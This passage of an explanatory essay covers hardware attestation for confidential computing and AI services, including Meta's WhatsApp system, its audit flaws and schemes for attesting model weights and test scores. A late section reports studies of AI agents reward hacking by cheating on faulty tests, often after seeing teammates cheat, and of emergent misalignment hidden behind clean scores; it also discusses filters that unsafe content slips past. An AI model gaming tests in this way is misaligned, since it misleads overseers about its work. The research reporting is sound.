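| BadRAM (AMD, 2024) | Usually physical | Firmware update and advice on physical security |
| TEE.fail (Intel and AMD, 2025) | Physical | No fix; out of scope |
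| Mior (AMD, 2026) | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | Firmware in August; platform update due in December |
| Skyfall (AMD, 2026) | Control of the hypervisor | Microcode in August; platform update due in November |

These exclusions also limit what a successful check means. TEE.fail forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's verification software gave it the highest trust level, "UpToDate". A verifier that compared the measurements with its reference values would have rejected that report, but a forger can just as easily fill in the expected values. "UpToDate" means that the machine has the updates Intel has issued. Intel issues none for attacks it considers out of scope, so an attacker may have extracted the keys of a machine that is up to date. A verifier that relied on chip model alone to rule out TEE.fail would have to reject every TDX server built on the affected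 generations, including those nobody has attacked.

Excluding physical attacks is defensible as engineering. The designers of the first TPMs also excluded physical tampering, and both companies published their limits before these attacks appeared. The exclusion is harder to reconcile with what customers expect from the technology. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes the technology's purpose as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data, so that a cloud provider cannot see its customers' computations. But the provider has physical possession of the servers, so it is able to carry out physical attacks that the threat model excludes.

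### The guarded data centre

Defenders answer that hardly anyone can get near the servers. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks, constant surveillance and six layers of physical access control. An intruder would have to bring in equipment, fit it to a running server and get the results out. An insider would find this easier, but would still risk leaving traces or having a colleague report it.

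The article quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, as saying it was a mistake to promise protection from the host altogether. She saw the aim as making it too expensive for anyone to force a provider to hand over its customers' data. A cloud company also has a strong commercial reason not to cheat, since a single whistleblower could destroy its customers' trust.

This defence makes cheating harder but not impossible. SGX.Fail recommends using SGX in this way, as an added obstacle and not as the only line of defence. De Meulemeester and colleagues list people who might still get the access needed for an attack: rogue technicians, anyone who handles the server in transit, and officials with legal power over the operator. The Ritual employee's article adds that in 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and ban the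 recipient from telling the customer. The figure is evidence that secret demands are routine, but not that any of them concerned a confidential virtual machine.

A verifier must also know that the server is in the guarded building. A TDX report shows that the processor is genuine but not who has it. When the article appeared, reports from Google's ordinary TDX machines carried no signature from Google about where the machines were. The article's author could have run the same published firmware in a basement and obtained a report that looked the same.

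Intel's answer is a Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement from the operator that it controls a particular processor. A verifier would check this signature along with Intel's. If the operator resets the processor's keys after a suspected leak, the processor gets a new identifier and the old endorsement no longer matches. Intel had published the specification but not the tools when the article appeared, and AMD had announced no equivalent. Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud reports already included a signature from the operator. A separate project, Proof of Cloud, sends human witnesses to confirm that a provider controls a given machine.

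These endorsements reverse the choice made twenty years earlier with Direct Anonymous Attestation, which hid the chip's identity. After TEE.fail, a careful verifier wants to know exactly which chip is attesting and whose building that chip is in.

Blockchain networks had relied on attestation so that strangers could join without anyone vouching for them, but they largely gave this up. According to the article, every network that published a response to the physical attacks either already had other controls on who could join or added them. The Secret Network, for example, lets machines in Microsoft's cloud join without manual approval, but other machines must be put on a list or approved by a vote.

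Using several operators can make false results easier to detect but secrets harder to protect. Suppose ten operators each have an independent 5% chance of being compromised. If all ten run the same calculation, a single honest operator can expose a false result, so a cheat would have to control all ten, which has a probability of 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. But if each operator also holds the same secret, any compromised operator can leak it, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. In practice the risks are not independent, because ten operators with the same processor share its flaws.

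### When the owner is the suspect

The guarded data centre is a good enough defence for a hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company and worries about hackers, other customers or a single dishonest administrator. The company pays the guards and wants to keep these people out as much as the hospital does. The defence also works for a firm that checks its own servers in a building it controls. It is weaker for a customer who fears that a government will secretly compel the provider to let officials in.

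Physical security is weakest as a safeguard when the verifier suspects the machine's owner, because the owner employs the guards. A film company suspects the viewer, a blockchain's users suspect whoever runs its machines, and a regulator might suspect an AI company of running a different model from the one it declared. An ownership endorsement does not help, since it only confirms that the suspect has the machine. An outside witness can confirm where a server was on the day of the visit, but the owner can fit the equipment for a physical attack the next day.

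Cheating also costs an owner much less than it costs an intruder. Suppose an owner has 10,000 servers and a verifier has recorded the identity of every processor, so that one stolen key cannot be used for two machines. TEE.fail took about 15 minutes to extract a key. At that rate, extracting every key would take 2,500 hours, or about six weeks for ten technicians. Preparation and failed attempts would add to this, but the expense would still be small for a company with 10,000 AI servers. If the verifier had not recorded the identities, the owner might need only one key.

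De Meulemeester and colleagues' figure of $159 for the equipment excludes labour and research. Research was the expensive part, but they published their designs, so an owner who copies the device does not have to repeat the research. The owner still needs skilled staff who will keep quiet. Any of these technicians could become a whistleblower, and for a company with a reputation to lose, that risk may be a better deterrent than the hardware.

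## Attestation in AI services, 2023 to 2026

AI companies adopted attestation in the same years that researchers were breaking it. They wanted to keep users' prompts and model weights secret. Many users did not want the company running a model to read their prompts. Weights are expensive to produce, but a thief can copy them like any other file.

Ordinary encryption protects neither the user's words nor the model's weights while the model is working, because the processor needs both unencrypted to compute an answer. Cryptographers have found ways to calculate on data that stays encrypted, but *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites reported times of hundreds of seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for language models. At 200 seconds per token, a 300-token summary would take almost 17 hours. A well-configured TEE slows ordinary, unencrypted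 computation by a few percent.

The problem was especially acute for WhatsApp because its messages are end-to-end encrypted. Its owner, Meta, cannot read them, so a model on Meta's servers cannot summarise them. Companies also have a legal reason to want this protection. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a subpoena cannot force a provider to hand over queries it cannot read.

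The main worry about the weights is theft by a capable government. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) cites a report by the research institute RAND that defines five levels of security for weights. RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for the top two, the levels it suggests for models with dangerous capabilities.

### Services and designs

Nvidia's H100 made confidential computing practical for large models by extending its protection to the GPU. Nvidia opened the chip's confidential mode to early users in 2023. In May 2024, OpenAI called for trusted computing on AI accelerators in general, so that weights would stay encrypted until they reached a chip whose identity had been verified.

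Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out special access for the company's engineers, even during a serious outage. Meta followed in April 2025 with Private Processing for WhatsApp (Meta, 2025). Gloria Z lists both as in production by June 2026, along with Google's private AI service and one from a smaller company, Tinfoil.

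| Company | System | What it is meant to protect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Private Cloud Compute | Users' requests, from Apple | In use |
| Meta | Private Processing | WhatsApp messages, from Meta | In use |
| Google | Private AI Compute | Users' requests, from Google | In use |
| Cohere | Model Vault Encrypted | Customers' data, from the cloud operator | Documented service |
| Nvidia | Confidential GPUs and a reference architecture | Weights and prompts, from the machine's operator | Chips in use; the architecture is a design for others to build |
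| OpenAI | Trusted computing for AI accelerators | Weights and prompts | Proposal |
| Anthropic | Confidential inference | Weights and prompts | Published design |

Anthropic wrote its design with Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, which describes the work as a research collaboration. The LessWrong post gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private services by mid-2027.

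### One request through WhatsApp's system

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, explains what happens when a WhatsApp user asks for a summary of her unread messages.

When a server launches a confidential virtual machine, AMD's security processor hashes the virtual machine's firmware, the core of its operating system, its startup settings and a small initial file system. This happens before a user requests attestation. The initial file system uses a stored hash to check the main file system, which then loads the application.

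The user's phone obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp client without identifying the user. It connects through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides the phone's internet address from Meta. Meta therefore picks a server without knowing who will use it, so a dishonest employee cannot easily steer one person's messages to a compromised machine.

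The phone sends a nonce. Software in the virtual machine generates a new pair of keys and asks the AMD chip for a signed report that covers the measurements, the new public key and the nonce. The WhatsApp app then checks that

- the signature leads back to AMD's root key, a copy of which is built into the app;
- the processor's firmware is recent enough;
- the nonce and the public key are the right ones;
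- the internet company Cloudflare, which keeps a log of the approved software, has signed the measurements, and nobody has revoked them.

The app sends messages only if every check passes, and it encrypts them so that only this virtual machine can read them.

The first machine, called the orchestrator, in turn checks the report of a second confidential virtual machine, which runs the language model, and then passes it the messages. The phone does not receive the second report before it sends the messages, so it relies on the orchestrator's measured code to do this properly. The phone also supplies minimum firmware versions, and the orchestrator applies the stricter of the phone's requirements and its own. The summary comes back encrypted, and neither machine is supposed to keep the messages.

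A user who has turned on reports in the app can export a record of the exchange. It contains the attestation reports, the certificates and Cloudflare's signatures, so a researcher can look up in the log which software version handled the request.

Some information can leave the protected machines by design. To get recent news, the model may write a web search, which goes unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers and then to a search engine. Meta allows up to five searches of 100 characters each per prompt, so a single prompt could send out as many as 500 characters drawn from a private conversation. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the searches, and the user can see them or turn the feature off.

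### How the hash of the weights gets into the report

The AMD chip takes its measurement at launch, and the weights arrive later. The virtual machine therefore contains a loader that hashes the weights and compares the result with a hash that Cloudflare has signed. It accepts the weights only if the two match. The signed hash then goes into a bundle with the nonce, the chip's certificates and similar signed hashes for the application and for the system prompt, which is the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. In outline,

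bundle = nonce, certificates, signed hashes of the weights, prompts and application

report = the chip's signature over (launch measurement, H(public key), H(bundle))

If Meta replaced the model, the loader would reject the new weights unless Meta logged their hash with Cloudflare, where outsiders could see it. As with a nested GPU report, the chip signs whatever the virtual machine gives it, so a verifier can trust the weight hash only after checking the launch measurement, which identifies the loader.

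Hashing many files together also requires care. If a scheme joins the contents of two files and hashes the result, files containing 12 and 34 produce the same hash as files containing 1 and 234, because both pairs join to form 1234. Gloria Z warns that a careless scheme of this sort could give two models with very different properties the same hash, even if nobody can break the hash function. The same can happen if the software hashes the weights and then alters them in a way that the measured code does not specify, for example by rounding them to run faster.

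*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports a minor weakness in how Meta hashed models and prompts: the hashes did not preserve the structure of the files. Meta did not change this, reasoning that the files contain no code and that internal reviews limit who can change them.

### Releasing the key to the weights

Meta runs its own model on its own servers, but a company that runs its model on someone else's servers also has to hide the weights from the operator. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the company encrypts the weights beforehand and stores the decryption key on a key server, so the encrypted file can be kept in ordinary cloud storage.

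When a confidential virtual machine starts, it generates a temporary key pair and sends the key server a signed report containing the public key and a measurement of its software. The key server checks the signature and compares the measurement with the approved value. If both are correct, it encrypts the model's decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the approved program, which holds the matching private key, can recover the decryption key and load the model. A server running altered software cannot decrypt the weights it stores.

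The protection is then only as good as the key server. The cloud provider's own key service is convenient, but an attacker who takes over the model company's cloud account could edit the rules and grant himself the key. Running a key server on the company's own machines avoids this, but its programmers must then implement the report checks correctly themselves. The third option, which RAND's top two levels effectively require, is to generate the key inside a TEE and never let it leave. This is the hardest to build because a confidential virtual machine may have nowhere to store a secret after it shuts down. For an especially risky model, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest disconnecting the key server except when an approved machine needs to load the weights.

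Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* calls it mutual attestation when the model company checks the machine before releasing the key and the user checks the machine before sending data.

### What outsiders can check

Publishing a program's source code does not by itself show what software a measurement identifies, because whoever compiles the program could add something that is not in the published code.

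A reproducible build solves this because anyone who compiles the published code with the same tools gets exactly the same file, and so the same measurement. A hospital could check a provider's software by building its own copy and comparing the hashes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that compiling is only the first of three steps. The developers must also package the program with its libraries and turn the package into an image that the hardware can launch, and a difference at any step changes the final measurement. If the build is not reproducible, analysts can use special tools to compare the finished program with its source code, or users can rely on a third party to build it.

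A transparency log guards against secret or selective changes to server software. Suppose a company wanted to connect one journalist's phone to a server with a back door. Her phone would refuse to connect unless the company put the altered version in the log, where everyone could see it. The company could still add a back door, but it would have to leave evidence, which is useful only if somebody outside the company examines new versions.

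Apple promised to publish the software image of every production version of Private Cloud Compute and to record each in a log that nobody could alter unnoticed. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) considered this the most impressive part of the plan. The developer Jeff Johnson, quoted in Tsai (2024), called it "a bad joke" because most of the software is closed source and researchers would have to reverse engineer it. Apple later released tools that let researchers run the server software on their own computers, with changes to the boot process and kernel that AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* describes as minor. Researchers can therefore study the software Apple runs, but finding a well-hidden back door would take them a long time.

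Meta promises to give eligible researchers its programs, in some cases after a delay of up to about 90 days while suppliers fix a flaw. It keeps its models and system prompts private and logs only their hashes. An outsider can therefore tell that Meta changed a prompt on a certain day but not what the new prompt contains.

Meta's log also depends on Cloudflare's honesty. Many public logs link their entries by hashes so that anyone can detect a deleted or rewritten entry, but Meta acknowledges that Cloudflare keeps a simple list. There is still a real obstacle to deceiving users through the log, because Meta would need Cloudflare's help or Cloudflare's signing key.

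### Settings that nobody measured

Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine Private Processing before launch. Six consultants spent February 2025 on the review, with access to the source code and servers. The report, by Hess and colleagues, lists 28 problems, eight of high severity. Several would have let someone inside Meta change what the system did without changing its measurement.

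One problem was that the virtual machine loaded a file of environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start, after the chip had taken the launch measurement. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that a malicious employee could have used one of these settings to make the machine run extra code, such as code that recorded every message on another server. The user's phone would still have received a genuine signature over the correct measurement and sent the messages.

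The machine also failed to measure the tables that list the hardware for the operating system. A hostile hypervisor could have added fake devices to those tables and used them to read the protected memory, and the report would again have looked normal.

Meta repaired the two flaws differently. It added the hardware tables to the measurement, so altering them now changes the measured value. The settings file is still not measured, but measured code now accepts only a fixed set of variables from it and rejects suspicious contents. Both repairs follow Trail of Bits' rule that software should either measure an input or treat it as hostile. The second repair leaves more room for error because it works only if the programmers have anticipated every dangerous setting.

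Other flaws concerned how the app and the servers checked the evidence:

- The reports contained no nonce from the phone. Someone who broke into one machine once could have kept its report and keys and used them on a fake server indefinitely.
- The app accepted entries from test logs that nobody was monitoring, so an employee could have registered malicious software there.
- The virtual machine checked its private files against the log, but the service started even when this check failed.
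- The machines running the language model did not check the GPU's report at all.

Meta fixed all four. Trail of Bits considered 16 of the 28 problems fully resolved before launch and four partly resolved. Meta chose to leave the remaining eight, which were minor. Two of the partly resolved problems were high-severity: outsiders still could not reproduce the software images from source, and the attestation reports did not fully prove that a processor belonged to Meta. A second firm, NCC Group, examined the same service in its *Public Report* (2025), which had 21 findings according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

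Trail of Bits saw these as implementation mistakes, not a basic fault in TEEs, and expected other companies to repeat them. Gloria Z thinks incomplete measurement may be the most likely way for such systems to fail. The auditors found the flaws because they could read the code and tamper with test machines, but a user looking at valid reports would have seen no sign of them.

### Who checks whom

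These AI services reverse the roles in Schoen's examples from 2003, in which a bank or a website inspected the customer's computer and could refuse her service. Now the customer's phone inspects the company's server and can refuse it if its software does not match the log. Without attestation, she would have to rely on Meta's word that nobody there reads her messages.

Attestation of Meta's server helps the user, judged by Schoen's test of whose interests the check serves. His remedy, owner override, would work against her because it would let Meta, as the server's owner, report that the server was running the approved software when it was running something else.

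The advantage depends on who writes the program that does the checking. In WhatsApp, that program is part of Meta's own app, so Meta chose its built-in keys and minimum versions and could relax them in an update. Researchers might notice by examining the app, but most users would not. An iPhone user depends on one company even more, because Apple makes the phone, the server and the software on both. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, Cohere's service uses Intel Trust Authority to judge the reports. When the server has an Intel processor, Intel both makes the chip and judges its reports.

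These systems protect well against a curious engineer or a hacker who has taken over the server's ordinary software, provided the hardware has no unpatched flaw. They protect less well against a company that has decided as a whole to cheat, because the owner of the servers can attack them physically. Hess and colleagues recommended making the servers tamper-evident and recording who had handled each processor. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an outside log, which makes it harder to pass off a stolen processor key as one of Meta's, but Meta still decides which machines are on the list. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI models in use, including attestation, and judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

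The reversal ends altogether when a customer runs a company's model on her own machine, because the computer's owner is again the party being inspected. In Nvidia's *Architecture Summary*, the model company supplies an encrypted model and a locked-down virtual machine, and whoever operates the hardware launches them but cannot read the weights or the users' prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also propose this for models on a customer's premises. The model company has good reason to want this arrangement, since any customer could otherwise copy the weights. But if the owner alters the virtual machine, even to fix a fault or remove a restriction, its measurement changes and the key server can refuse her the decryption key. The model company could also stop approving her version, and her machine could then not load the model the next time it started.

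## What attested weights and software say about a model's behaviour

As Schoen pointed out in 2003, a hash identifies software but does not show whether it is good or bad. A key server that rejects an altered virtual machine therefore cannot distinguish a repair from sabotage. The same is true of a model's weights. If someone retrains a model to help with crimes it used to refuse, the new version gets a different hash, but the two hashes do not show which version is dangerous.

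People who ask which model a server is running usually want to know how that model will behave. Attestation identifies the model, but they need some other way to infer its behaviour from its identity.

### Properties instead of identities

Soon after the dispute over owner override, two groups of researchers tried to attest what software does instead of which software it is. In *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) observed that a verifier usually needs to know whether a program obeys some security rule, rather than whether it is, say, Outlook 5.1. The verifier can infer this from the program's hash only if it trusts the program's vendor. Patches make the inference harder, since ten optional patches allow 1,024 (2^10) versions of a program.

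Haldar and colleagues proposed a trusted virtual machine of the kind that runs Java programs. It executes other programs itself, so it can inspect their code and monitor what they do, unlike a confidential virtual machine. The verifier sends it a small checking program, and it runs the check and signs the result. Any program that passes the check is acceptable, whoever wrote it. For example, Samba could have passed a check on how a file server handles files, even though Microsoft didn't make it.

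They tried this on a file-sharing network similar to Gnutella, where an attacker could flood a victim with traffic by falsely announcing that the victim had popular files. Their checker tested whether each outgoing message gave the sender's own address and offered a file that existed. Sending 5,000 messages took about ten seconds with or without the checker.

The checks took little work because the properties were simple. The checker could confirm that a file existed, but not that its contents matched its name. Haldar and colleagues acknowledged that few code analysis methods covered the properties a remote verifier would want, since most researchers had worked on protecting a computer from malicious programs. The trusted virtual machine itself also needed ordinary attestation by hash, so somebody still had to examine that program and vouch for it.

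In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, Sadeghi and Stüble worried more about discrimination. Like Schoen, they feared that verifiers would accept only a few mainstream systems. Ideally, a chip would determine for itself whether a machine had a given property, such as keeping its programs strictly separate. They judged this "difficult, if not impossible", and noted that even the companies selling films and music could not formally specify the properties they wanted.

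They therefore added a trusted third party, which would examine each software configuration and sign a certificate that it had the property. In one version of the scheme, the TPM receives this certificate along with the verifier's nonce and compares the configuration named in the certificate with its own registers. If they match, the TPM signs a statement that the machine has the property, without revealing to the verifier which software the machine runs. For example, a bank could require a browser that protects passwords without learning which browser the customer uses.

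Someone still has to pay for examining all those configurations, which was also the difficulty with Bechtold's rule against misuse. The certificate can also become false while the hash stays the same, if a researcher discovers a flaw in software the third party has already approved. Sadeghi and Stüble considered certificates that expire quickly but called this solution unsatisfying.

Both schemes need someone to determine how the software behaves. This is harder for an AI model than for a browser, because an examiner cannot read billions of weights the way she might read source code. She mostly has to run the model and see what it does.

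### A test score tied to a hash

When an auditor tests a commercial model, the company does not want to hand over its weights, and the auditor does not want to hand over the test questions, because the company could train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposed sending both the weights and the questions to a TEE, which runs the test and signs the score.

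The first step, which is optional, prepares a smaller copy of the model. The company checks the TEE's attestation report and sends in its weights, encrypted so that only this TEE can read them. The TEE quantises the model, rounding its weights to fewer digits so that they take up less memory. It hashes both versions and publishes a signed statement that the smaller version came from the original.

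For the audit itself, the company and the auditor each check a fresh report and send in the encrypted model, test program and test questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, an enclosure that keeps the test program and the model from interfering with the rest of the software. It publishes only the overall score, in a transparency log. In the last step, a user connects to a third TEE, which collects the earlier reports from the log and refuses to load any model whose hash does not match them. In outline,

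audit report = signature over (launch measurement, H(model), H(test program), H(questions), score)

answer report = signature over (launch measurement, H(model), prompt, answer, score)

The user can therefore tell which model produced her answer and how that model scored, without seeing the weights or the test questions.

Schnabl and colleagues built this on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model whose weights they rounded to four bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests: multiple-choice questions from the widely used MMLU set, articles to summarise, and messages meant to elicit toxic answers.

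| | Rounded model in the TEE | Rounded model on an ordinary processor | Full model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

At 1.84 tokens per second, an audit that needs 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours, compared with 8 minutes on the GPU. Their headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for an ordinary processor. By their listed prices, the TEE costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of this expense comes from running the model without a GPU, and they expected that GPUs with confidential computing could cut the overhead to about five times.

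Even a signed score is imprecise. The rounded model got between 48.6% and 52.6% of the multiple-choice questions right in three runs on different machines. Schnabl and colleagues attribute this variation mainly to randomness in how the model chooses its words. With 500 questions and a score near 50%, the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points either way. A company could gain a few points by repeating the test and publishing only its best result, so the log would have to include every run.

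A larger problem is that the protocol lets a company audit the rounded copy and serve the full model, on the argument that one approximates the other. The signed statement shows that the TEE made the copy from the original, but not that the two behave alike. In this experiment, the full model scored 7.5 points higher than the copy on multiple-choice questions. A customer who cares about some other behaviour cannot assume that rounding leaves it unchanged.

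### From training data to answers

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) avoids the rounded copy for models that fit in one GPU's memory, and it covers more of a model's history. The system was built on an Intel TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H100. For each operation, such as training, fine-tuning, testing or answering a question, measured software hashes the inputs and outputs and puts the hashes in an attestation report with evidence about the GPU. A verifier can link the reports. One might show that a company trained a certain model on a certain dataset, another that this model got a certain test score, and another that it wrote a certain answer.

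Training data is awkward to hash because it often doesn't fit in protected memory. The program reads records from an ordinary disk as it needs them, usually in random order. If the software hashed the file beforehand, a dishonest operator could then change a record, so the software has to hash each record as the program reads it. A chained hash like the TPM's would give a different result for every reading order. PAL\*M instead multiplies the hashes together and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime, which gives the same result in any order.

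As a toy example, suppose three records have the hashes 5, 8 and 12 and the prime is 97. The product of the hashes is 480, which leaves a remainder of 92 when divided by 97, and the order in which the program reads the records doesn't affect this. If the operator replaces the second record with one whose hash is 9, the product is 540 and the remainder is 55. The software hashes each record together with its position number, so supplying the eighth record when the program requests the third also changes the result.

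Chantasantitam and colleagues found the extra work modest for long operations. With the data on disk, training GPT-2, a small model, took 425 minutes instead of 401, and testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU took 8.8 minutes instead of 7.8. Answering a single question took 43 seconds instead of 15, because hashing the weights took about 27 seconds. A session of 50 questions needed only one such hash and took 256 seconds instead of 227.

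They also used a formal verification tool to confirm that, under the protocol, an operator who controls the rest of the machine cannot forge the evidence. That result assumes sound hardware and excludes side channels and physical attacks, like those that have exposed Intel's attestation keys. They leave training across many machines, which is how companies train their largest models, to future work.

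PAL\*M uses the word "property" more narrowly than Sadeghi and Stüble did in 2004. They used it to describe how a machine behaves, whereas in PAL\*M the property is that a stated operation on stated inputs produced a stated output. If someone trains a model on poisoned data, PAL\*M will produce a correct proof that the model came from that data. The verifier still needs an authority that has examined the dataset and published its hash.

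### A valid proof of a fallible filter

Other developers want to attest a safeguard instead of the whole model. For example, they may want to keep an agent's instructions secret but still convince users that a safety filter checks its answers. In Jin and colleagues' design, the hardware measures the public filter before the developer loads the private agent into the attested environment. The attestation detected every change in their tampering tests.

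The protection added 34% to the delay on average, and producing each report took another tenth of a second. It also required a larger server, which cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent. The added delay and expense are tolerable for a chatbot talking to people.

The filter was much less reliable than the proof. Jin and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on a collection of messages to chatbots. It caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of the content it flagged was safe. At that rate, 46 of every 100 unsafe items would get through, each with a valid proof that the filter had checked it.

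Users can recognise the filter's measurement only if its code is public, so a dishonest developer could test wording on a copy until some passes, rather than rely on the filter's chance errors. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents its proof while misleading users with false advice. They also suggest accepting only agents made of text instructions, because a private agent that can run commands inside the attested environment might bypass the filter altogether.

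Jin and colleagues also did not attest Llama Guard itself, which ran outside the protected environment. The measured program sent each message to an outside service with a request to apply Llama Guard, and it reached the agent's main model, GPT-5.1, in the same way. The measurement would have stayed the same if the service had used a weaker filter. They leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

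They warn that developers should not advertise this evidence as proof of safety. They want researchers to agree on which filters are good enough, using shared tests and attempts to break the filters, because few users can judge a filter themselves. This would give researchers the job that Sadeghi and Stüble gave to a trusted third party.

### From loaded weights to good behaviour

A valid report can support several claims about an AI system, and each needs assumptions that the previous one did not.

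| Claim | What it adds | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The server loaded these weights | The model's identity | The hardware is sound, and measured software hashed the same weights that it went on to use |
| The server ran this software | The filters, settings and instructions around the model | The measurement covers everything that can change what the software does |
| This answer came from that model and software | A link between one answer and one system | The measured software computed the answer itself and recorded it correctly |
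| The model got this score on this test | Evidence of how the model behaves on the test's questions | The test is sound, and the provider serves the model under the conditions of the test |
| The model will behave well | A prediction about new situations | New situations resemble the test in every way that matters |

Verifying a model's weights depends on verifying the software that measures them. In Meta's system, for example, measured software hashes the weights. But a verifier can identify the software without identifying the weights, as in Jin and colleagues' experiment, where the reports identified the program that called the filter but not the filter's weights.

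A hospital worried about a provider reading its records may need only the first two claims, but the privacy it wants still depends partly on the model's behaviour. A TEE keeps the operator from reading a private document. Duddu and He point out that a model inside one can still reveal secrets in its answers, for example when a person may ask questions about someone else's document but should not see all of it. Their design therefore trains the model to resist questions that would reveal secrets and adds a monitor that rewrites answers containing sensitive details.

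A machine can record and sign the past events that the first four claims describe. The fifth claim is about the future, so it needs a further assumption that a signature can't supply. Two studies show how a correct score can mislead.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test of their code. The only way to pass that test was to cheat, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault. Agents that used the model gpt-5.6-luna and worked alone cheated 7% of the time. Other agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

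The weights were the same each time. An attested test of agents working alone would have given an accurate score of 7%, correctly tied to the model's hash, but a customer who then used the model in a team could have seen it cheat almost every time.

Small changes in wording also mattered. When Vaid told single agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and weren't told this. If a company added such a sentence to a measured system prompt, the prompt's hash would change and a verifier could notice. But a teammate's work reaches the agent as ordinary input, like a user's question. Software can hash that input and include it in a report, as PAL\*M does, but the verifier will have no reference value to compare the hash with, because the input is new each time.

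Vaid recommends that evaluations let agents see the graded work of other agents. An auditor could make the score from an attested test more informative by adding this. It would help with the situation Vaid found, but not with those nobody has thought to test. The 94% is also not an estimate for agents doing real work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

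The second study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), concerns what a model has learned but does not yet show. Training a model on bad data in one subject can make it misbehave in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. The study describes models trained on 6,000 examples with different proportions of incorrect data. A pattern of internal activity linked to misalignment became active when only 5% of the examples (300) were incorrect, while the models still scored 0% on the test for misalignment. Misaligned answers began to appear only when the proportion of incorrect data reached a point between 25% and 75%.

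If a TEE had run that test, it would have correctly signed the 0% score. The internal pattern is a warning sign, not misbehaviour, so a model trained on 300 bad examples might never harm anyone. But its score would not distinguish it from a model trained only on correct data. A training report like PAL\*M's would identify the dataset, and an examiner with access to the data could look for the 300 examples. Measured software could also check for the internal pattern if researchers already knew which pattern to look for.

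### Catching a substituted model

Even a perfect test is of limited use if a provider can test one model and serve another. Providers have a motive to do this, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list such downgrades, along with hidden biases and back doors, among the risks of using a model that only its provider can inspect. They note that red-team tests, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, cannot show whether the provider is serving the expected version.

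Without attestation, a customer would have to detect a substituted model from its answers. Suppose a provider advertises a model that gets 58.9% of multiple-choice questions right but serves one that gets 51.4%, as in Schnabl and colleagues' comparison. The customer would need to ask roughly 340 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The provider might also recognise the test questions and send them to the advertised model.

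Comparing hashes avoids both problems. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the TEE will not load a model that does not match the audited one, which protects customers from their first question onward, as long as their questions go to an attested machine. The same check catches honest mistakes, such as an engineer deploying the wrong version. It can also settle later disputes. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court which model was driving and that it had passed its audit. A user who received a harmful answer could take the signed report to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

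Because each score is tied to a specific hash, any retraining, however slight, produces a new hash that has no score. A company that updates its model every week would have to repeat the audit every week or let its customers rely on an old one. This is the patch problem that Haldar and colleagues described, except that each update also requires rerunning a test. Attesting only the filter lets the developer change the agent without another audit, but users then learn less about the agent.

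Very large models are even harder to check because many don't fit in the memory of a single TEE, although Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight GPUs suggest that this limit is easing. Mathematical proofs of correct computation need no trusted hardware, but Jin, Zhang and colleagues cite a system that needs up to 15 minutes of extra computation for one token from a model with 13 billion weights.

AFTUNE checks only samples of a model's computation. The provider runs the model on ordinary hardware and divides the computation into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers. It stores the numbers that pass between blocks and sends their hashes to the customer, so it cannot change the numbers later without being detected. The customer then picks some blocks at random, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) recomputes them from the stored numbers without showing the customer the weights.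 The TEE checks that the results match, allowing for small rounding differences.

If a provider had falsified 5% of the blocks, checking 60 random blocks would detect the fraud with a probability of 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Random checks should therefore deter a provider from serving a cheaper model to everyone. They are much less effective against a provider that falsifies a single important answer, because a customer who checks one answer in a hundred would probably miss it. The customer would also learn of any fraud only after relying on the answer.

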